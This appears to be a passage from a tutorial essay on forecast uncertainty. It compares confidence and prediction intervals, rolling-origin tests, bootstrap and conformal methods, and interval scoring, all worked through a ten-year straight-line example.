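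Participants' answers also changed too little with the size of the advantage. For some participants, Hofman and colleagues raised the special boulder's average from 104 to 116 metres, which increased its true chance of winning from 57% to 76%. Estimates rose by about 10 percentage points among people who saw prediction intervals or the animation, but by only 3 among those who saw confidence intervals. Many in the confidence interval group had already answered close to 100% for the small advantage.

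Scientific figures make this harder because error bars can mean different things. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, which found that 49% of error bars showed a standard error, 42% showed a standard deviation, and 5% were unexplained. With 1,000 observations, a bar showing one standard deviation is about 32 times as long as one showing one standard error.

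### Doctors, data scientists and faculty

The boulder experiments used members of the public, who may have had little practice with error bars. Hofman and colleagues suspected that scientists would make the same mistake, and noticed that even their own results looked more impressive to them when drawn with standard errors.

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. All of them saw the same findings, but their graphs showed the uncertainty in the averages, the variability of individual outcomes, or both. They then answered questions about how large and important the findings were.

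Experts who saw only the uncertainty in the averages could greatly overestimate the effects of treatments. Also showing how much individual outcomes varied made experts' judgments more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the findings unchanged. Scientists therefore have less reason to fear that showing this variability will make their work look worse.

This result is more encouraging than the survey of economists, where adding a scatter plot to the statistics helped only somewhat. The difference may be that the economists still had a table of coefficients that seemed to answer the questions, while a reader who sees both intervals in one picture can hardly miss that they differ. The survey didn't test this explanation, since none of the economists saw the fitted line with both intervals.

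### Do the results apply to forecasts?

The boulder experiments compared two groups, and Zhang and colleagues asked about treatment effects. A forecaster's chart usually shows a line rising or falling over time, and the future lies beyond the range of the data.

Kale, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) studied a closer situation in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*. They compared error bars, many lines drawn on one chart, and animations showing one possible outcome at a time. People were better at judging which trend had produced the data when they saw the animations. However, this task was about the true line, and a display that helps people recognise a trend may not help them predict the next observation around it.

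In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight chart designs and found that when a chart emphasises the averages, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge an effect by the distance between the averages. A thick fitted line through a pale band could likewise lead readers to overlook the band, though the experiment was about effect sizes, not forecasts.

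*Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged relationships from scatterplots. The researchers expected that drawing the predictive uncertainty would make the judgments more accurate, but accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. The researchers suggest that people may have had trouble reading the intervals, or that the displays were too similar to make a difference.

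Such experiments are hard to compare partly because the word "uncertainty" covers several quantities. Mason, Cook and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation* that the field lacks a clear definition of uncertainty. A display that works well for the uncertainty in a line may work badly for the scatter of new observations, so a finding that one chart shows uncertainty "better" is hard to use without knowing which of the two was tested.

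The survey and the boulder game also used 1,000 observations, which makes the error in the averages or the line tiny, so the only serious mistake readers could make was to ignore the noise. In the forecast for year 15, the error in the line is slightly larger than the noise, so a reader who ignored the noise would be less wrong than the economists were. But a reader could also ignore the error in the line, by expecting year 15 to fall as close to the line as the ten points do. Neither study tested how often people do that.

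Neither study tested forecasts that share an error, as those for years 11 to 15 do. Five separate error bars on a chart don't show the shared error, so a reader could easily expect the forecast errors to cancel out.

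## Building, checking and reporting an interval

The procedure below starts with deciding what the interval should contain, because readers can't tell which interval they are looking at if the forecaster never made that decision. The arithmetic comes after the checks.

1. Name the target. At year 15 the standard error is 1.09 for the true line, 1.48 for one observation and 1.24 for the average of years 14 to 16. For a date, invert one of the intervals, as in the forecasts of when a trend reaches a threshold.
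2. Plot the residuals against each input and against time. A bend suggests a curve, a spread that changes from left to right suggests weights, and long runs on one side of zero suggest correlated noise. In the ten-year example the input is time, so one plot does both jobs.
3. Compare the forecast's distance from the weighted mean of the inputs with the spread of the data. Year 15 is 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, while the furthest data points are only 1.6 away.
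4. List the inputs that nobody will know in advance, and add a term for each.
5. Calculate the interval, then test the method on past data.
6. Report the interval with its target and its assumptions.

The problem in step 4 can sometimes be avoided. The textbook chapter *5.6 Forecasting with regression* suggests fitting the outcome to an input's value from several periods earlier. A forecaster who needs sales two years ahead can relate sales to the oil price two years before, which is already known. The older price may predict sales less well, but the residuals then show how much accuracy is lost.

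### Rolling-origin tests

A rolling-origin test puts the forecaster back at earlier dates. Fit the line to an early stretch of the data, forecast the years after it, record the errors, move forward a year and repeat. With five years in each fit, the ten observations give these errors (outcome minus forecast):

| Years in the fit | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
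| 1–5 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 2–6 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −1.3 | 0.6 | |
| 3–7 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.7 | | |
| 4–8 | −1.7 | 0.0 | | | |
| 5–9 | 1.5 | | | | |
| Typical error | 1.49 | 0.46 | 2.08 | 0.45 | 2.40 |
| Formula, with σ = 1 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.92 | 2.19 | 2.47 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error. For predictions one year ahead, it agrees well with the formula for a five-point fit. The typical errors in the other columns vary erratically because each comes from so few errors, with only one for predictions five years ahead.

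The test has to repeat everything the forecaster did, including the choice of model. Free Range Statistics simulated 10,000 series and fitted each in two ways. When the software was given the right number of terms, the prediction intervals contained only slightly fewer outcomes than they should have. When it chose the terms from the data, coverage was noticeably worse, and the gap grew with the forecast horizon. A forecaster who chooses the model once, using all the data, and then tests it on the early years would miss this loss of coverage.

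If the model has inputs that need forecasting, it is worth running the test twice, once with the values the forecaster would have predicted at the time and once with the actual values. The difference between the two sets of errors shows how much of the error comes from forecasting the inputs.

### Intervals built from past errors

Once there are enough past forecast errors at the right horizon, they can replace the formula. An 80% interval runs from the new forecast plus the 10th percentile of the errors to the new forecast plus the 90th percentile. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. It also corrects a steady bias, because the interval moves up if past outcomes were usually above the forecasts.

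In one simulation in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, Lee and Scholtes (2013) added a constant error, equal to the standard deviation of the noise, to every forecast. The usual 80% intervals then contained only 59% of outcomes one step ahead, while intervals built from past forecast errors contained 78%.

Collecting forecast errors from successive fits requires the same number of observations in every fit. If the fits grow longer as the test moves forward, the early errors come from less certain lines than the later ones, and the collection doesn't describe any single forecast. But a fixed length leaves out data that could make the forecast more precise. One year ahead, the prediction standard error is 1.45 for a line fitted to five years, compared with 1.21 for a line fitted to all ten.

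The method also requires the distribution of forecast errors to stay the same over time. Refitting a straight line to a moving window achieves this for both the fixed line and the random walk with drift, the two models that were hard to tell apart earlier, because the steady trend cancels out of the forecast error. With a long enough series, the forecaster could therefore get a reasonable interval without knowing which model is right.

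Lee and Scholtes found that forecasts up to ten steps ahead need about 120 observations, with 20 to 30 in each fit. Even then, the intervals were somewhat narrow at long horizons. They also have the same width whatever the input, so they don't widen for an unusual oil price as intervals from the regression formula do.

W. Williams and M. Goodman proposed refitting the model at every date in 1971, but this was so tedious that Gardner still knew of no applications in 1988. In *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, Gardner (1988) instead fitted each model once, measured the variance of its errors at each horizon, and used a multiplier that is safe for noise of any shape. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/k² of any distribution with a finite variance is more than k standard deviations from its mean. Setting 1/k² to 5% gives k = 4.47 instead of 1.96.

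On 111 series from a forecasting competition, these 95% intervals contained 95.8% of later outcomes, compared with 79.1% for normal intervals. The Chebyshev multiplier is far too large for most distributions, but the later errors were larger than the fitted ones, which partly offset the excess width. Gardner gives this as the main reason the method worked and warns that it may not do as well on other data. On series with fewer than 20 fitted observations, the 95% intervals contained only 82.7% of outcomes.

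### The residual bootstrap

The residual bootstrap keeps the straight line but lets the residuals supply the shape of the noise. Zhang and Politis (2020), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals with asymptotic conditional validity and unconditional guarantees*, set out the steps, which for year 15 are:

1. Fit the line and keep the ten residuals.
2. Draw ten residuals at random, with replacement, and add them to the fitted line to make ten artificial outcomes.
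3. Fit a new line to the artificial outcomes and read off its height at year 15.
4. Draw one more residual and add it to the original line's height at year 15, which gives an artificial new observation.
5. Record the difference between the artificial observation and the new line.
6. Repeat thousands of times, and find the distance that 95% of the differences don't exceed. The interval extends that far on each side of the original forecast.

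Step 4 supplies the new-observation term. For the ten years, we can calculate the bootstrap variance without running the bootstrap. The mean squared residual is 0.8, so the differences have a variance of 0.8 × (1.194 + 1) = 1.755. If the forecaster skips the extra draw and compares the new line with the original one, the variance is 0.8 × 1.194 = 0.955. This is 0.8 times the variance of the fitted line, so the result is an interval for the line, even if the software labels it a prediction interval.

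It is also common to include the noise but leave out the error in the fitted line. The recipe in *3.5 Prediction intervals* simulates future values by drawing errors from past residuals, without refitting the model. For year 15, this would leave out the error in the line, which makes up more than half of the variance.

The factor of 0.8 is also a fault. Residuals are smaller than the noise, so bootstrap standard errors are too small by a factor of √((n − p)/n), where p is the number of coefficients, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) points out. With 1,000 observations the difference is negligible. With ten, the factor is 0.89, and the 95% interval for year 15 is about 40 ± 2.5, compared with ± 3.4 from the formula. Multiplying the residuals by √(10/8) before resampling widens it to about ± 2.8. Most of the remaining gap arises because the formula uses a larger multiplier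 to allow for the uncertainty in s, and the bootstrap has no equivalent.

Another remedy is to draw from leave-one-out residuals, each measured from a line fitted without that point. In Zhang and Politis's simulations with 100 observations, the 95% interval contained at least 95% of possible outcomes in 24% of samples with the ordinary bootstrap and in 81% with the leave-one-out version. For the ten years, the leave-one-out version gives a prediction standard error of 1.74, which is now larger than the formula's 1.48.

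### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't require the relationship to be linear or the noise to have a particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the split version, in which the forecaster fits any model to one part of the data and measures its absolute errors on the rest. To get the half-width of a 95% interval from m held-out errors, the forecaster sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 0.95 × (m + 1), rounded up.

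The guarantee holds if the new error is exchangeable with the m held-out errors, which means that reordering the errors would not change their joint distribution. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks. With 19 held-out errors, it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so it is no larger than the biggest held-out error 95% of the time.

By the same count, ten points are not enough. If the forecaster fits the line to years 1 to 5 and holds out years 6 to 10, the rule requires the sixth smallest of five errors, which does not exist. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) defines the interval as infinitely wide in this case. Five errors can support a guarantee of at most 5/6, or 83%.

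The guarantee doesn't apply to an 80% interval for year 15 either. The line fitted to years 1 to 5 gives 37.6 for year 15, and the largest of the five held-out errors is 2.4, so the interval would be 37.6 ± 2.4. But the new error is not exchangeable with the held-out ones, because they come from one to five years beyond the fit and year 15 is ten years beyond it. With σ = 1, the typical error is between 1.45 and 2.47 at the held-out years and 3.95 at year 15.

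Dependence between neighbouring years also breaks exchangeability, but it does less harm than a change in the series' behaviour. Barber and Pananjady proved that dependence reduces coverage only slightly if the series behaves the same way over time and the influence of past values fades quickly compared with the length of the series. Stocker and colleagues simulated a jump in the average outcome of one standard deviation of the noise. The coverage of 90% intervals fell to about 84%, and the held-out errors could not have revealed the jump because it came just after the held-out period.

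There are two main repairs:

- Give recent errors more weight. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage by a weighted sum of the differences between each past distribution and the new one. The loss is small if the old, dissimilar errors have little weight.
- Adjust the stated coverage after every outcome, widening the next interval after a miss and narrowing it slightly after a success.

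Both repairs kept coverage near 90% in the simulation by Stocker and colleagues, as long as the weights declined gradually. Using only the last 50 errors lowered coverage to 81%. The second repair needs a steady supply of outcomes, so it works for a shop's daily sales forecasts but not for a one-off forecast for year 15.

More elaborate methods don't always produce much better intervals. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight methods on monthly sales data, forecasting up to 12 months ahead. A conformal method with separate errors for each horizon did best. Ordinary intervals from the model's own formula came second, and three of the more elaborate methods fell short of the stated 90% coverage.

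### What ten points can support

| Method | What it assumes | Data it needs | Result for year 15 at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression formula | Straight line, independent normal noise | A few more points than coefficients | 40 ± 3.4 |
| Residual bootstrap | Straight line, independent noise of one shape | Enough residuals to show that shape | about 40 ± 2.5, or ± 2.8 after rescaling |
| Chebyshev multiplier | Future errors have the estimated variance | 20 points or more | 40 ± 6.6 |
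| Past forecast errors | Errors keep the same distribution | About 120 points for ten horizons | only one error to use |
| Split conformal | New error exchangeable with held-out errors | At least 19 held-out errors | infinitely wide |

Each alternative uses data in place of an assumption, and a forecaster with ten points has little data. The formula is still the best starting point, but the forecaster then has to justify its assumptions from knowledge of the subject, because ten points can hardly test them.

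### Scoring coverage and width together

Coverage alone is a poor test of an interval. As *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes, a forecaster who always answers "between minus infinity and infinity" has perfect coverage. The interval score, which goes back to Robert Winkler in 1972, charges for width as well:

score = width + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval)

Here α is the stated miss rate, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the outcome. Lower scores are better. A miss by one unit adds 40 to the score of a 95% interval and 10 to that of an 80% interval.

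Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose the forecaster raises the lower limit by a small amount d. The interval becomes narrower by d, but the penalty rises by 2d/α whenever the outcome is below the limit. The gain and the expected loss balance when the chance of an outcome below the limit is α/2. The same holds for the upper limit, so the best 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability on each side.

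As an example, we can give each of the five one-year-ahead forecasts from the rolling-origin test an 80% interval, using the s from its own five-year fit. The multiplier is 1.638 because each fit has only 3 degrees of freedom.

| Interval | Outcomes inside | Average width | Average penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the line | 3 of 5 | 3.15 | 2.13 | 5.28 |
| Prediction interval | 4 of 5 | 4.35 | 0.42 | 4.77 |
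| Prediction interval, doubled | 5 of 5 | 8.70 | 0 | 8.70 |

The prediction interval has the best score. The line's interval is narrower but is penalized for two misses, in years 8 and 9. The doubled interval has no misses but scores worst because it is so wide.

Five forecasts are weak evidence, however. At 95%, all five outcomes fall inside both intervals, so the narrower interval for the line gets the better score, 6.1 against 8.5. A true miss rate of 5% means only one miss in twenty forecasts on average, and a test can penalise an interval for being too narrow only if it includes some misses.

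A larger simulation in Modern Forecasting's *How confident are you?* shows that coverage alone can mislead. Across 1,000 simulated seasonal series, the 95% intervals from a model that ignored the seasons had 95.8% coverage. Those from the correct model, with its parameters estimated from the data, had 93.8%. The wrong model's coverage was slightly closer to 95%, but its intervals were more than twice as wide and its interval score was about twice as high.

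Scores are in the units of the outcome, so if a company's sales are in the millions and its staff in the dozens, the average score across the two would depend almost entirely on the sales. The usual remedies are to divide each score by the score of a standard method on the same series or to take logarithms first.

### The probability of passing a threshold

Planners often need a probability more than an interval. Suppose a power station can meet a demand of 42 and the forecaster wants the chance that demand in year 15 will be higher. The capacity is 2 above the predicted demand, or 1.35 prediction standard errors, and a t variable with 8 degrees of freedom exceeds 1.35 about 11% of the time. Using the standard error of the line instead would give 5%, which is the chance that the true line, rather than the demand itself, is above 42 in that year.

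The answer depends heavily on the model. Under the random walk with drift, the forecast is 41 with a standard error of 5.03, and the chance of exceeding 42 is 42%. A forecaster who gives the fixed line a probability of 80% and the random walk 20% can combine the two:

0.8 × 11% + 0.2 × 42% = 17%

With the same weights, the average variance is 0.8 × 2.19 + 0.2 × 25.3 = 6.81. The difference between the two forecasts adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 0.16. The combined standard error is therefore √(6.81 + 0.16) = 2.64, compared with 1.48 for the fixed line alone.

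The 80% is a judgement, and another forecaster might say 60%. Stating it is much better than widening the interval without saying so, because readers can see the number and replace it with their own.

### Widening by judgement

Some widening of the interval is often justified, because the formula can't include the chance that the model is wrong. The amount should be based on past errors where they exist. If the errors in a rolling-origin test are typically 1.3 times the calculated standard error, the forecaster can multiply the interval's width by 1.3. If there are too few past errors, putting weights on named alternatives, like the 80% and 20% above, at least gives a reason for the extra width.

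A worse method is to calculate intervals from several models and report the lowest and highest limits. freerangestats.info's *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* shows an example where the result is far too wide, because a single bad model can stretch the interval. Weighting the models reduces the effect of an unlikely one.

There is a good case against routinely widening every interval, because not all intervals are too narrow. When Lee and Scholtes fitted a random walk to a series that in fact returned to a fixed average, the usual 80% intervals contained 92% of outcomes ten steps ahead. The formula intervals in Sabashvili's comparison met their target, and doubling the width of either set would have made it worse.

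An interval that is too wide also costs money. Suppose each unit of the power station's capacity costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand in year 15 costs 8. Another unit of capacity is worth building if the chance of needing it is above 1/8. With the prediction standard error of 1.48, the planner builds up to 41.8. If the forecaster doubles the standard error to be safe, the planner builds up to 43.7. If the original standard error was right, the extra capacity costs about 1.8 and saves only about 0.8 in expected shortage costs.

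A forecaster may still be tempted to report too wide an interval, since a wide interval is hard to prove wrong. Yaniv and Foster explain in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* that a coarse estimate is more likely to be right but tells the listener less. Yaniv and Foster (1997) later argued that the standard for judging estimates should take account of the people who use them to make decisions. A range of 20 to 60 for year 15 would almost certainly contain the outcome, but it would not help anyone decide how much capacity to build.

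If a forecaster doubles an interval without saying so, a cautious planner who knows that published intervals tend to be too narrow may double it again. Publishing the calculated interval next to the widened one prevents this.

### What to report

For year 15, a complete statement could read:

> The forecast for the single observation in year 15 is 40, with a 95% prediction interval of 36.6 to 43.4. Both come from a straight line fitted to ten yearly observations (years 1 to 10), and both assume that the trend stays straight and that the noise is independent from year to year. If there is a 20% chance that the level drifts instead, the standard error rises from 1.5 to 2.6.

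Every band on a chart needs a label that identifies what it covers, such as "95% range for the average outcome" or "95% range for one year's outcome". "95% interval" and "uncertainty" are too vague because they could describe either band. The chart should also show the data points, so readers can check the scatter, and mark where the data end and extrapolation begins.

A forecast of several years benefits from a few simulated futures. Each should have its own line, sampled from the uncertainty in the fit, and its own noise around that line. Readers can then see that a future above the forecast in year 11 tends to be above it in year 15 too.

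A reader can recalculate any prediction or interval from an unweighted straight-line fit using six numbers, given here for the ten years of data: the intercept (10), the slope (2), s (1), the number of observations (10), the mean input (5.5) and the sum of the inputs' squared distances from that mean (82.5). A reader who needs the other interval, or a forecast for year 12 instead of year 15, can work it out without asking for the data.
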